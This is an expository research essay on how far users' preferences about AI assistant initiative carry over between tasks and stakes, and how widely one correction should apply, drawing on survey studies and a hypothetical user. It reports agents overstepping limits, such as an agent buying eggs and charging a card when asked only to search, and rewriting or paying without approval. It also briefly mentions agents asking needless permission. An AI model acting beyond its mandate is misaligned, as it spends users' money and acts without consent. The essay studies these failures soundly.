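# Whether a user's preferences about AI initiative carry over between tasks and stakes, and how far one correction should reach

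## Initiative preferences, transfer and scope

An AI assistant that can edit files, run code, buy things and send messages can often do more than its user asked for. Some people welcome the extra work and others resent it, and the same person may welcome it in one situation and resent it in another. The assistant can learn from a user's reactions how much initiative that user wants. One question is whether reactions to one kind of task, or to a trivial one, predict what the user will accept in a different or more serious task. Another is how many later situations a single complaint should apply to.

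A hypothetical user, Ruth, runs a small software team. On Monday she asks her assistant to correct the spelling in a project report. It does so but also rewrites the second paragraph. Ruth restores her old wording and types "stop doing that", which the assistant saves in its memory. On Tuesday she asks it to repair a function in the team's code that gets dates wrong, order the week's groceries, and draft a message asking a colleague, Tom, for his sales figures. In each job, the assistant could do something she didn't ask for. It could fix a second function in the same file that has the same fault, buy a similar coffee because the shop has run out of her usual one, and chase Tom if he doesn't answer in time. Monday's correction might apply to all of these extras or to none of them.

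### What counts as unrequested

An unrequested action is anything an assistant does that the user did not ask for, such as rewriting the paragraph. Other cases are harder to classify because requests are short and leave most of the work unstated. Users rarely list which actions are off-limits, as *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out, so an agent has to infer the limits from context. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's written rules for its models' behavior, says a model that acts through tools should fill in missing details while carefully controlling its effects on the outside world. Ruth's request therefore includes some things she never mentioned.

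Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, offer a workable test. They define a user's "effective mandate" as what a reasonable user would think they had authorized, given the literal request, any limits or permissions that came with it, and any approvals from earlier in the session. The mandate covers necessary side work. If repairing Ruth's date function changes the inputs it takes, the assistant may also update every line that calls it, because the program would otherwise break. Repairing the second function goes beyond the mandate, and Lim and Neo judge an unauthorized change the same way whether it is correct or botched. They count reading files and running tests as acceptable initiative because neither has side effects. That works for source code but less well for private records. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve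 Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) classifies an agent's reading of a user's bank activity to help with a travel budget as overreach, although the reading changes nothing.

A user may want an action they didn't request. Ruth, for example, may be delighted to have the second function repaired. A user's initiative preference is how much unrequested action they want in a given situation.

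### Initiative levels

The assistant has several options between ignoring the second function and silently repairing it. An initiative level is how far the assistant goes without being asked, and five levels are enough for most purposes.

| Initiative level | The second faulty function | Tom has not replied |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | The assistant leaves the function alone and does not mention it | The assistant waits for Ruth to notice |
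| Prepare | It works out a repair in a separate copy of the code and does not show it | It writes a reminder and leaves it among the drafts |
| Suggest | It points out the fault and leaves the repair to Ruth | It tells Ruth that a reminder might help |
| Act after approval | It offers the repair and applies it once Ruth agrees | It shows Ruth the reminder and sends it once she agrees |
| Act and report | It repairs the function and lists the change in its summary | It sends the reminder and tells Ruth |

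Ladders like this are older than AI assistants. In *Who's Got the Monkey?*, an article on managers' time, Oncken and Wass (1974) set out five degrees of initiative for employees, from "wait until told" up to "act on own, then routinely report". They advised managers to agree on a degree for each problem an employee takes away, so the same employee might act freely on one matter and need permission for the next.

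There is no standard ladder for machines. Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, review earlier versions with three to ten steps and find no consensus. Their own five levels, for functions in cars, include one missing from the table, in which the system goes ahead unless the user vetoes the action. This level would fall between the last two rows. For example, Ruth would get a notice that the reminder to Tom will go out at four o'clock unless she objects. The "prepare" level comes from Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), who distinguish preparing, suggesting and executing in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*. The table has no row for clarifying questions, although Oncken and Wass gave "ask what to do" its own degree, and Kaur, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in their *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents*, list clarifying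 among an agent's options, along with staying passive, recommending, warning and acting. A question about what Ruth wants done with the dates is separate from the ladder because her answer settles what the request is.

Initiative also differs from autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They grade it by the user's role, from operator at the lowest level to observer at the highest. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent can still be designed to consult its user before every step. An assistant could work on Ruth's date function for three hours without contacting her, which is a lot of autonomy, and return only the repair she asked for.

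### Three kinds of unrequested action

Research on assistants mostly calls all of this "proactivity", which Oh and colleagues define as anticipatory behavior that addresses a user's needs "without an explicit request". In *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI*, Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) object that people use the word loosely, applying it to simple reminders as readily as to systems that act on a user's goals. When learning from complaints, it helps to distinguish three things.

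An assistant can add unrequested work to a task the user requested. Monday's rewriting and the repair of the second function are both examples.

The assistant can act without approval. Ruth asked for groceries, so buying them is within the task, but she expected to look over the basket first. The assistant pays before she has seen the basket, which contains the other brand of coffee.

The assistant can also contact someone when no request is open. On Thursday evening, for example, it messages Ruth to tell her that Tom's figures are late.

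In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) give each of these a separate setting in their scheme of preferences for personal agents: task expansion, autonomy level and proactive outreach. The settings can vary independently. Ruth might want no added work but be happy for the assistant to pay for groceries without her reviewing the order, and to alert her at any hour. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) similarly lists straying outside the task and taking a consequential step within it without asking as separate failures. It also lists the opposite fault, asking for permission the agent did not need.

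Real incidents often mix the kinds. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a journalist asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs in his neighborhood. It bought a dozen through a delivery service and charged about $31 to his card. The agent had both turned a search into a purchase and spent money without approval. If the journalist had typed "stop doing that", he could have meant either fault. An agent that learned only to stop turning searches into purchases could still pay without checking when he did ask it to buy something, whereas one that learned to ask before paying would check with him then too. A reminder that goes straight to Tom also mixes two kinds, because nobody requested the contact and Ruth did not approve the message.

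### Domain and stakes

A domain is a kind of task, such as drafting text, writing code, buying things or sending messages. Ruth's Monday and Tuesday cover all four. These divisions are a matter of choice, and researchers draw them differently. Li and colleagues use only two contexts, work and personal life, and give the example of a user who lets an agent act freely on work tasks but wants to confirm any message to family. Oh and colleagues describe a developer who allows unsupervised edits to test code, which checks whether a program works, but reviews every edit to the program itself. Both kinds of edit fall under writing code, which the list above treats as a single domain. So a claim that preferences carry over "between domains" means little unless we know how much the domains differ. Finding that preferences carry over from one kind of code edit to another is a much weaker result than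 finding that they carry over from code to groceries.

Stakes are how much is lost if an action turns out to be unwanted, including how hard it is to undo and whom it affects. Lim and Neo grade the consequences of coding agents' unauthorized actions on a ten-point scale based on these factors. Edits that one command can reverse are near the bottom, changes to a team's shared settings are in the middle, and emails to outside parties, which can't be recalled, are one step from the top. Telling the user afterwards does not lower the grade, because it doesn't undo the effect. For everyday assistants, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* uses four types of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

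Stakes can change while the domain stays the same. If Ruth dislikes an edit to code on her own laptop, she can undo it in a minute, but the same edit to software that customers are using could take her a weekend to fix. In ordinary use, though, stakes and domain usually change together. Purchases always involve money and messages nearly always involve someone else, whereas a draft usually involves neither. If Ruth accepts a rewritten sentence and then objects to the substitute coffee, she may feel differently about shopping, or she may only mind when the stakes are higher. The assistant can't tell which from those two reactions. It would need to see her respond to a cheap purchase and an expensive one, or to a private draft and one that had already gone out.

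### Transfer and scope

Transfer occurs when a preference learned in one domain, or at one level of stakes, correctly predicts the preference in another. Li and colleagues write a preference as *p*(*u*, *c*, *a*, *t*), the setting that user *u* wants in context *c* for attribute *a*, such as the autonomy level, at time *t*. In this notation, transfer across domains means that an assistant that knows the value for one *c* can work out the value for another, for the same user and attribute.

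A preference can carry over between two tasks even if the person's settings for them differ. Suppose people generally let an assistant go further with code than with purchases, and Ruth always wants one level less initiative than other people do. Her settings for code and groceries would differ, but the assistant could still predict either from the other. It could not predict the person-by-task component, the part of a preference that is specific to one person on one task and isn't explained by the person's general tendency or the task's average. Only data can show how large that part is compared with the other two.

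A correction is feedback in which a user objects to something the assistant did. Its scope is the set of future situations to which it applies. "Stop doing that" doesn't specify a scope, so Ruth may have meant that one report, her prose in general, or extra work of any kind. An assistant can also turn a correction into a standing rule, which is a stored instruction such as allow, ask or never that settles later cases of a given kind, but someone then has to decide which cases count as that kind.

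Suppose Ruth meant her complaint to cover her own wording, wherever it appears. On Tuesday the assistant finds the fault in the second function but, with Monday's complaint in its memory, does not mention it, though Ruth would have been glad to hear of it. This is overgeneralization, applying a correction to situations the user did not mean it to cover. Now suppose the assistant had instead filed the complaint under "project reports". On Tuesday Ruth writes two sentences of her own into the message to Tom and asks for a spelling check, and the assistant rephrases both. This is undergeneralization, failing to apply a correction where the user meant it to apply.

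The assistant can be too cautious and too presumptuous at once, because the scope it remembers for a correction can include cases Ruth didn't mean and leave out cases she did. If it takes her correction to apply to "project reports", it may rephrase her message, but it won't fix a wrong page number in the next report, which Ruth would have welcomed. Making the assistant more timid or bolder overall would not solve both problems.

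Evidence about how well preferences transfer between tasks is also evidence about where a correction should apply. If preferences transferred perfectly, Monday's objection would show what Ruth wants in code, shopping and messages, and every correction could apply everywhere. If they did not transfer at all, each correction would hold only for its own task, and Ruth would have to object again in each new one. If they transfer partially, a correction should apply in some situations and not others.

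They are not the only evidence. Ruth may have objected to the new paragraph because it was worse than hers, not because the assistant took initiative. She can also set the scope herself. If she says "never change anything I didn't ask you to change, anywhere", that is an instruction, and statistics about what users like her tend to accept don't justify ignoring it. Transfer matters most in the common case where a user complains briefly and doesn't elaborate.

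For much of the history of personal software, the question of whether preferences carry over between tasks hardly arose. A complaint to a word processor could not affect a shopping site, and a chatbot without memory lost the complaint when the conversation ended. Assistants in 2026 have neither limit. Li and colleagues describe personal agents, such as the open-source assistant OpenClaw, that act for one person across messaging, files and scheduling over long periods. Wang and colleagues note that agents that write and run code and pay with stored card details are already in use. A user's remark about a paragraph can now affect what the same assistant does weeks later, when it is about to spend money.

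Approvals carry over in the same way. If Ruth says "good, go ahead" to one repair, the assistant has to judge how many later repairs she has agreed to. Under Lim and Neo's rules for grading agents, earlier approval of a similar step counts in an agent's favor, while stretching a permission to cases without precedent counts against it. Either way, much depends on what the assistant stored. If it kept only "good, go ahead", without the report and the spelling request that came before, it can't tell on Tuesday which of her jobs she meant.

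## How much of a preference belongs to the person and how much to the task

Ruth's objection to the rewritten paragraph could have several causes. She may want less initiative than most people, whatever the task. Nearly everyone may dislike having their writing rewritten. She may be easygoing about initiative in general but proud of her prose. Or she may have been tired on Monday and would have accepted the same change on Wednesday. Only the first cause would help an assistant predict how she will react if it repairs a function or orders a substitute coffee.

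### A preference as a sum

Statisticians separate causes like these by writing each answer as a sum. If we number the initiative levels from 0 upwards, the level that a person gives for a task is:

preferred level = overall mean + person + task + person-by-task component + noise

The overall mean is the average over all people and tasks. The person term is how far a person's average lies above or below that mean, and the task term is how far a task's average does. The person-by-task component is what remains of a person's stable preference about a task after subtracting the mean and those two terms. Noise is anything that would change if we asked the same person the same question again, such as mood or a misread question.

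Suppose the overall mean is 2.0 and Ruth's person term is −0.5. Rewriting has a task term of −0.3, and Ruth's own component for rewriting is −0.8. Adding these gives her a stable preference of 0.4 for rewriting, which is close to wanting nothing done. If code repair has a task term of +0.4 and her component for it is +0.6, her preference for code repair is 2.5. Ruth wants less initiative than average overall, but she would let the assistant go slightly further with her code than the average person would.

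Each term has a variance, which measures how widely its values spread. The terms are uncorrelated in the model, so their variances add up to the total variance.

We can now work out how well people's preferences on one task predict their preferences on another. The usual measure is the correlation, *r*, which is 0 when one gives no help in predicting the other and 1 when it predicts it exactly. On a single task, everybody's answer contains the same overall mean and the same task term, so neither affects who wants more than whom. People differ only in the person term, the person-by-task component and noise. A given person brings the same person term to both tasks, but the other two parts are different each time. The two answers therefore vary together only as much as the person term varies. Dividing that by the total variance among people on one task gives:

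*r* = *V*(person) / [*V*(person) + *V*(person-by-task) + *V*(noise)]

The formula leaves out the variance between tasks, so a preference can carry over even between tasks where people want very different levels of initiative.

### Fourteen functions in a car

The only published split between person and task for initiative levels appears to come from research on cars. Zepf and colleagues surveyed 126 drivers, 115 of them living in Germany, about 14 functions, ranging from adjusting the seat to overtaking the vehicle ahead. For each function, drivers chose among the researchers' five levels: the driver does everything (0), the car suggests (1), the car acts with approval (2), the car acts unless vetoed (3), or the car simply acts (4). Drivers could tick more than one level, but ticked only one in 1,562 of the 1,764 answers.

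Most drivers wanted to stay in control. They ticked level 0 most often, followed by level 2. On average, they gave the car the most freedom with weather updates (2.77) and ambient lighting (2.48). Traffic news, driving mode, navigation, parking spaces, temperature and seat position all averaged between 1.58 and 1.77. Overtaking averaged 1.48, phone calls 1.25, text messages 1.15, changing the song 1.11, and starting to drive 1.07. Starting a movie had the lowest average, at 0.53.

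Zepf and colleagues split the variance in these answers. Differences between functions accounted for 20%, and differences between people for another 20%. The remaining 60% combined noise with individual preferences about particular functions, and a single round of answers cannot separate the two.

We can use the published averages to convert these percentages into levels. A function's average is typically about half a level from the overall mean of 1.6. People account for the same share of the variance as functions do, so a driver's general tendency is also typically about half a level from the mean. The remaining variation is larger, at nearly a full level. So even if we know how much initiative a driver generally wants, and how much drivers generally want for text messages, our guess of how much that driver wants for text messages will typically be off by almost one level.

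The drivers also rated every function on twelve characteristics, which gives some idea of why the functions differ. Drivers who chose higher levels tended to give higher ratings for improved safety and lower ratings for safety risk, privacy violation and social risk, meaning the chance of embarrassment or disapproval. The researchers trained several statistical models to predict the chosen levels from the ratings, then measured how much the best model's score fell when they scrambled the ratings for one characteristic. Safety risk mattered most, followed by social risk and improved safety. Urgency and repetitiveness made no measurable difference. Even scrambling safety risk lowered the score by only about two percentage points, so no single characteristic explains much of the variation.

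Designers would like to use such ratings for functions that nobody has surveyed yet. To test this, Zepf and colleagues trained each model on 13 functions and had it predict ratings for the fourteenth, repeating this for every function. The models ranked the functions fairly well, with rank correlations between predicted and actual averages of 0.61 to 0.73 across models. But the predicted averages were too close together. One model's ranged from 1.42 to 2.03, while the actual averages ranged from 0.51 to 2.81.

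The models did much worse with individuals. Given one answer that included a certain level and one that did not, they gave the higher probability to the one that did 60 to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers did not test whether individual preferences transfer between functions, so this result cannot rule it out. Their models used a driver's ratings of the function in question, but not the levels the same driver had picked for the other 13 functions, which a personal assistant would have. The result suggests that function characteristics can help set a default for a new function. We have to go back to the variance split to find out how much a driver's own record would add.

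### What one reaction predicts about another

For any one function, the variance among drivers' answers is the 20% due to the person plus the 60% remainder, or 80% of the total. The correlation between drivers' answers on two functions is therefore 0.20/0.80, or 0.25.

More observations help, because quirks and noise partly cancel out in an average. With *n* functions observed, the person variance stays at 0.20 but the remainder shrinks to 0.60/*n*. The correlation between that average and the answer on a new function is:

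*r* = 0.20 / √[(0.20 + 0.60/*n*) × 0.80]

| Other functions observed | Correlation with the answer on a new function | Share of the differences between people explained | Share of the driver's deviation to carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 6% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 16% | 0.63 |
| 13 | 0.45 | 20% | 0.81 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 25% | 1.00 |

The correlation can never exceed 0.50, however many functions the car observes. Even if the car learned the driver's general tendency exactly, the driver's answer on a new function would still depend on preferences specific to that function and on noise.

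The last column of the table shows how to use the evidence. If a driver chooses level 4 for weather updates, which is 1.23 levels above the average for that function, the best guess for that driver's text messages is the text-message average plus a quarter of the difference. That gives 1.15 + 0.31 = 1.46, about halfway between making suggestions and acting with approval. The weather answer improves the guess a little, but a car that also used level 4 for text messages would be badly wrong for most such drivers.

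The same arithmetic applies to complaints. If the car figures held for Ruth's assistant, and her reaction on Monday put her one level below the average for rewriting, the assistant should lower its estimate of her level for code repair by a quarter of a level. That change is too small to justify not telling her about a serious fault in the second function. Nobody knows whether the car figures hold for office work and shopping.

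The correlation of 0.25 is approximate even for cars. Zepf and colleagues report the variance split in one sentence, without margins of error. If their method counted some of the noise as differences between people, the correlation would be closer to 0.19. They also sampled only 14 functions, and a different selection could give a different split.

The formula also assumes that every pair of functions is equally related. The 14 functions form 91 pairs, and 0.25 is a kind of average correlation across them. Phone calls and text messages probably have more in common than phone calls and seat positions. An average of 0.25 could come from a correlation of 0.40 between similar functions and 0.20 between dissimilar ones. That difference would justify an assistant that works in several domains in carrying a reaction to one message over to other messages while giving it less weight in shopping. The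 survey data could be used to test whether such clusters exist, but the published analysis does not include this test.

### Quirks or noise

The calculations so far have treated the 60% remainder as one quantity, but what an assistant should do depends on how much of it is noise. If the remainder is mostly stable, people really do want different things in different tasks, whereas if it is mostly noise, their underlying preferences are much more consistent across tasks than their answers.

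If half of the remainder is noise, the variance in drivers' true preferences on one function consists of 0.20 from the person and 0.30 from the person-by-task component. True preferences on two functions then correlate at 0.20/0.50, or 0.40, although the answers correlate at only 0.25. The true correlation would be 0.25 if none of the remainder were noise, and 1 if all of it were.

Asking the same people about the same function twice would show how much of the remainder is stable quirk and how much is noise. Noise changes from one answer to the next, so the more strongly the two sets of answers correlate, the more of the remainder is stable.

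| Share of the remainder that is noise | Correlation between two answers about the same function | Correlation between true preferences on two functions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| One third | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Half | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Two thirds | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The middle column also shows which kind of evidence an assistant should prefer. Reactions to other tasks can never predict a reaction with a correlation above 0.50. A single earlier reaction to the same task predicts better if less than two thirds of the remainder is noise. In that case, seeing once how Ruth handles a substitute in her groceries would predict her next reaction to one better than any number of observations of her editing. If noise makes up more than two thirds, many pooled reactions from different tasks would tell the assistant more than one earlier reaction to the same task.

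Researchers would need to choose the timing and wording of the second round carefully. People who answer again after ten minutes may just remember what they said, while those who answer after a month may picture a different situation. Zepf and colleagues deliberately named the functions without describing any circumstances, so one driver may have thought of texting a partner and another of texting an employer. If the same driver thinks of the partner in May and the employer in June, the two answers will differ and look like noise, even though the driver's view about whom the car may text hasn't changed. Researchers could prevent this by describing the recipient and the message in the same words both times.

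*Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* applies the same kind of split to people's impressions of others, but does not treat the person term as clear evidence of individual taste. Someone who rates every voice as attractive may like voices more than other people do, or may just favor the top of the scale. The levels in the car survey describe concrete behavior, which probably reduces this effect. But a driver who ticked "with approval" throughout just to finish the forty-minute survey would still count as having a consistent preference.

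Repeating a single task, however, cannot show whether a preference belongs to the person in general. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that each participant's rate of overreliance, or going along with an AI system's advice when it is wrong, was stable throughout the study, and describes this as an individual trait. In the model, though, stability on one task reflects the sum of the person term and the person-by-task component. The rate was only marginally correlated with personality scores, which could mean that the habit is specific to the task, or that it is general but personality questionnaires miss it. To separate the person term from the person-by-task component, we need to test the same people repeatedly on several tasks.

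### Nine domains of everyday life

The car functions are all small jobs in one setting. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range. It reports a survey of 289 adults in the United States who had used AI before. The survey had 45 scenarios, five in each of nine domains, and each person saw one randomly chosen scenario from every domain. The main question was how much of the task the person would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

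| Domain | Mean answer (0–4) | One of its five scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Finding and booking flights and hotels |
| Communication | 2.37 | Drafting messages and emails |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 | Writing and debugging code |
| Household | 2.09 | Adjusting lighting and temperature |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Canceling unused subscriptions |
| Workplace support | 1.96 | Preparing expense claims |
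| Physical health | 1.95 | Tracking medication |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Drafting stories and articles |
| Mental health | 1.51 | Keeping a journal |

Apart from mental health, the domains differ by less than half a point. People disagreed much more within each domain. In personal finance, for example, 18.7% of answers were "none" and 17.0% were "the entire amount". The domain alone is therefore a poor guide to what a particular user wants. Part of the disagreement arises because different people saw different finance scenarios, such as analyzing a financial report or managing credit.

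Wheeler and colleagues then fit a regression, which estimates how answers change with one factor while holding the others fixed. Trust in the AI agent had the largest effect: for each additional point of trust in the agent on the task at hand, people wanted it to do 0.47 points more. Their general attitude to AI, which they had rated at the start of the survey, had a coefficient of 0.028, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Going from "very negative" to "very positive" would add only about a tenth of a point.

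If a person's overall view of AI doesn't predict how much they would delegate, that looks like strong evidence that preferences depend on the task rather than the person. People may then have no general tendency that an assistant could learn.

But the regression holds trust fixed, and general attitude may affect preferences through trust. Suppose people who like AI trust it somewhat more on every task and therefore hand over more work. If each point of general attitude raised trust by half a point, it would raise the preferred amount by about 0.24 points (0.5 × 0.47). The coefficient for general attitude would exclude this increase, because the regression compares people who trust the agent equally on the task. The coefficient could then be close to zero even though people who like AI delegate more in every domain. Wheeler and colleagues report only the adjusted coefficient, so we cannot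 tell how large the overall effect is.

The trust coefficient also calls for caution, because people rated their trust in the agent in the same block of questions as how much they wanted it to do. Someone who had just asked for the entire task to be automated might report high trust partly to be consistent.

One experiment gives some support to the idea that general attitudes affect behavior through trust on particular tasks, an indirect effect that the survey could have missed. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures with a simulated AI assistant. In each of 30 rounds, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, and they could earn a bonus for good performance. A questionnaire beforehand measured their general readiness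 to trust automation. Each additional point on its five-point scale was associated with expecting the assistant to be 8.4 percentage points more accurate at the start of a task. People who expected the assistant to be more accurate let it make more of the decisions.

Beliefs also spread from one task to the next. The researchers had fixed the assistant's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures, so its performance on one task was a poor guide to its performance on another. Still, people who ended one task rating the assistant 10 points higher began the next rating it about 3 points higher. This estimate comes from a model that allows for stable differences between people, so some of what looks like a general tendency may be the effect of recent experience. If an assistant has just botched Ruth's report, she may want less initiative from it with her code for a while.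 The model at the start of this section cannot represent this change because it treats the person term as constant.

The most direct evidence would be the correlation between the same person's answers in different domains. Wheeler and colleagues do not report it in the paper or its appendix. Their regression method estimates a related figure as an intermediate step, to account for each person answering nine times, but they don't publish that either. Calculating the correlation from their data and averaging it over the 36 possible pairs of domains could give a reasonable estimate of how much people's preferences carry over.

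The data are too sparse to estimate the correlation between any particular pair of tasks. Coding and message drafting are both among the 45 scenarios, but each person had a one-in-five chance of seeing each, so only about 12 of the 289 participants would have rated both. In a sample that small, a true correlation of 0.25 would come out negative about one time in five. Only one person in 625 would be expected to see all four of the scenarios closest to the domains of Ruth's week (coding, article writing, message drafting and travel booking), so it is more likely than not that no participant did.

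### Stated wishes and actual reactions

Both surveys measure what people say they would want from imagined systems. Neither exposed respondents to real consequences, such as a car system sending a text message without approval or an agent booking the wrong flight. Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge that preferences may change once people experience real errors and benefits.

The surveys also differ in how closely their questions relate to unrequested action. The car survey is fairly close, since its levels describe how much a car should do before the driver steps in. Wheeler and colleagues asked about delegation, meaning how much of a task an AI system should do. Someone might want an agent to handle all of a flight booking but be furious if it also booked a hotel.

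There is some evidence that people misjudge their own wishes about AI help. Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, showed 50 people pairs of emails and asked which one they would rather have AI draft. The 16 emails varied in urgency, effort, the sender's importance, and whether they were routine. Participants later ranked urgency as the factor that mattered most, but it had no overall effect on their choices. Only effort had a statistically significant effect. A simple rule that weighted the factors by people's own rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices correctly, compared with 61.3% for a rule that used weights taken from the choices.

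The gap between the rules is small, and the finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Participants were wrong about *why* they wanted help, but this doesn't show that they were wrong about *when* they wanted it. The car survey did not rely on people's explanations, because Zepf and colleagues asked about the preferred level and the characteristics separately and worked out the connection statistically. The choices in the email study were also hypothetical, so it doesn't show how people react to a draft they didn't ask for.

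In both the car study and the email study, the features of a task predicted people's average preferences much better than any one person's. In the email study, effort predicted fairly well which emails people in general wanted drafted, with a rank correlation of 0.60. But the best predictions of individual choices were right only about 61% of the time, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common answer.

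Oh and colleagues come closest to testing several everyday domains with the same people. Their participants compare pairs of agents in four scenarios: study scheduling, grocery shopping, delivery changes and email writing, but not coding. In each pair, one agent goes as far as the user prefers and the other goes too far or not far enough. Each scenario specifies what the user prefers. Two call for approval first and two allow the agent to act alone. The comparison therefore shows whether people value an agent that respects a given preference, but not whether a participant who wants to approve groceries also wants to approve emails.

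No published study appears to have measured how the same people react to unrequested action by an AI assistant in drafting, code, purchases and messages. Such a study would need a working assistant that sometimes did extra work. It would also need several tasks in each domain, to show whether preferences carry over more easily within a domain than between domains, and at least two rounds some weeks apart, to separate each person's lasting quirks from noise. For now, the best substitutes are studies that compare other habits, such as sharing personal data and taking risks, across settings in the same people.

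## What data-sharing choices and risk-taking show about prediction across domains

Letting an AI agent use personal data and taking risks are both similar, but not identical, to tolerating unrequested action. To order Ruth's groceries, her assistant needs her address and card number. She can let it fetch them whenever a job requires them, make it ask each time, or refuse. These options are close to the initiative levels "act and report", "act after approval" and "do nothing". But refusing to share her card number may leave her without groceries, while refusing the repair of the second function means losing only that repair.

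Risks and unrequested actions can both turn out well or badly, but in studies of risk-taking, people say what they themselves would do. When the assistant buys a different coffee, it decides to take the risk and Ruth bears the consequences. She might love rock climbing and still hate it when anyone changes her sentences.

### Permissions for an imaginary assistant

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 203 US adults to imagine training a personal assistant of the future. Each person answered 20 permission questions. The questions covered eight domains: entertainment, health and fitness, smart home, travel, shopping, work, social life and finance. In one question, the user wants last year's tax filing, and a tax tool requests the user's Social Security number. People could answer "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no,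 but ask me next time" or "never share".

People were more cautious in some domains than in others, choosing "always share" for 55.6% of requests in entertainment but only 22.2% in finance. To measure how much each person varied across domains, Wu and colleagues calculated the proportion of requests the person allowed in each domain, then the standard deviation of those proportions. This is 0 for someone who allows the same proportion everywhere, and 0.5 for someone who allows everything in half the domains and nothing in the rest. It was below 0.1 for 46.3% of people and below 0.2 for 73.4%. Only 8.9% were fully consistent across domains. Wu and colleagues conclude that people tend to grant similar permissions in different contexts.

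A person's standard deviation can be below 0.2 even if one domain differs greatly from the rest, as when they allow 90% of requests in seven domains but only 35% in finance. An assistant that generalized from the other seven domains would share far too much of this person's financial data.

A person's choices can also vary little across domains simply because everyone chooses alike. If everyone allowed 90% of requests in every domain, each person would look very consistent, but their choices in travel would not help us predict how they differ from others in finance. To judge whether choices in one domain help with this, we would need to know how much overall permissiveness varies between people. Wu and colleagues show this variation in a color chart but don't report a number for it.

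The same caution applies to consistency within domains. About 85% of people allowed every request or denied every one in entertainment, and about as many did so in smart home. In work, health and social life, 49 to 56% did, and in shopping, finance and travel, only 32 to 44%. But entertainment requests were easy to accept. For the movie database, for example, 92% of answers were one of the two kinds of yes. The smart-home questions all concerned one tool, which controlled the lights.

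People's data-sharing choices can differ widely within a single domain. For travel tasks, people chose "always share" for 43.9% of calendar requests but only 17.8% of requests to their cloud storage, where the assistant was looking for passport scans and visas. They seem to have cared more about the document requested than about its use for a trip.

Five of the 20 questions came closer to unrequested action, because the assistant also asked for data it did not need for the job. In those five, 78.8% of people answered "never share" at least once, compared with 68.0% in the other fifteen. The consistency figures exclude these five questions and cover only data that a job requires, so they can't show whether someone who tolerates an unnecessary request in one domain will tolerate it in another.

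### Predicting the next permission

Wu and colleagues then built a two-part system to predict whether a user would allow a request. The first part is o3-mini, a language model from OpenAI. It receives the user's earlier decisions, each with the query, tool and type of data, and a short description of the user, including age range, education, experience with AI and concern about privacy. The model predicts "allow" or "deny" and outputs a confidence level.

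The second part uses collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's choices from those of people who have chosen similarly. It links every user to the requests that user has answered. It learns a list of numbers for each user and each request from these links, then combines the user's list with the request's list into a score. If the score clearly favors one answer, the system adds that answer to the language model's instructions as another example.

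To test the system, the researchers split the questions into five parts, trained it on four and had it predict the fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every part.

| Earlier queries from the user | Accuracy | Share of denied requests that the system wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 4 to 16 (full history) | 85.1% | 15.2% |

Combining the language model with collaborative filtering helped only slightly. With full history, the language model alone scored 84.4% and collaborative filtering alone 83.3%. The combined system's accuracy rose to 94.4% when it answered only the requests it was most confident about, but those were only about a quarter of the total.

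These figures look less impressive next to always guessing "allow". Of the 7,563 decisions that Wu and colleagues scored, 5,244 were "allow", so that guess would be right 69.3% of the time, more often than the system without history. But it would catch none of the refusals, while the system without history caught about 69% of them. With full history, the system made roughly half as many errors as always guessing "allow" would.

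Wu and colleagues also left the hardest cases out of the scoring. They kept only the firm answers, "always share" and "never share", and dropped every answer that included "ask me next time". On average, people gave firm answers to less than half of the requests. The researchers also excluded 22 people who gave firm answers in fewer than five queries. The system therefore never had to predict that a user would want to be asked, which is often what an assistant most needs to know before it does something extra.

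*PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) reused these data and kept all four answers. It gave language models a user's experience with AI and attitudes to privacy, but none of the user's decisions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted the user's actual answer 42.7% of the time. Guessing the most common answer to each question was right 54.0% of the time, though this method had a small advantage because the user's own answer was included in the count.

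Most people's answers are thus quite informative about what a given user will answer, which affects how we should read the 85.1%. In Wu and colleagues' study, nearly everyone gave the same answer about their music listening history, while people split about evenly over account credentials. A system that has learned this can predict a user's answer about music without any information about that user. Wu and colleagues do not report how accurate the most common answer to each question would have been on the firm answers, so we can't tell how much of the system's success came from information about the individual.

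The system was also often wrong about sharing payment details, where it was right only 59.1% of the time. Most of these errors were cautious, since it refused 87.5% of the payment requests that users would have allowed.

### Was it transfer?

The five-part test doesn't isolate transfer between domains. Because the researchers split the data by question, a system predicting one finance decision could have used the same person's other finance decisions. A stricter test would hide all of a person's finance answers and predict them from that person's answers in other domains. The data are public, so other researchers could run this test.

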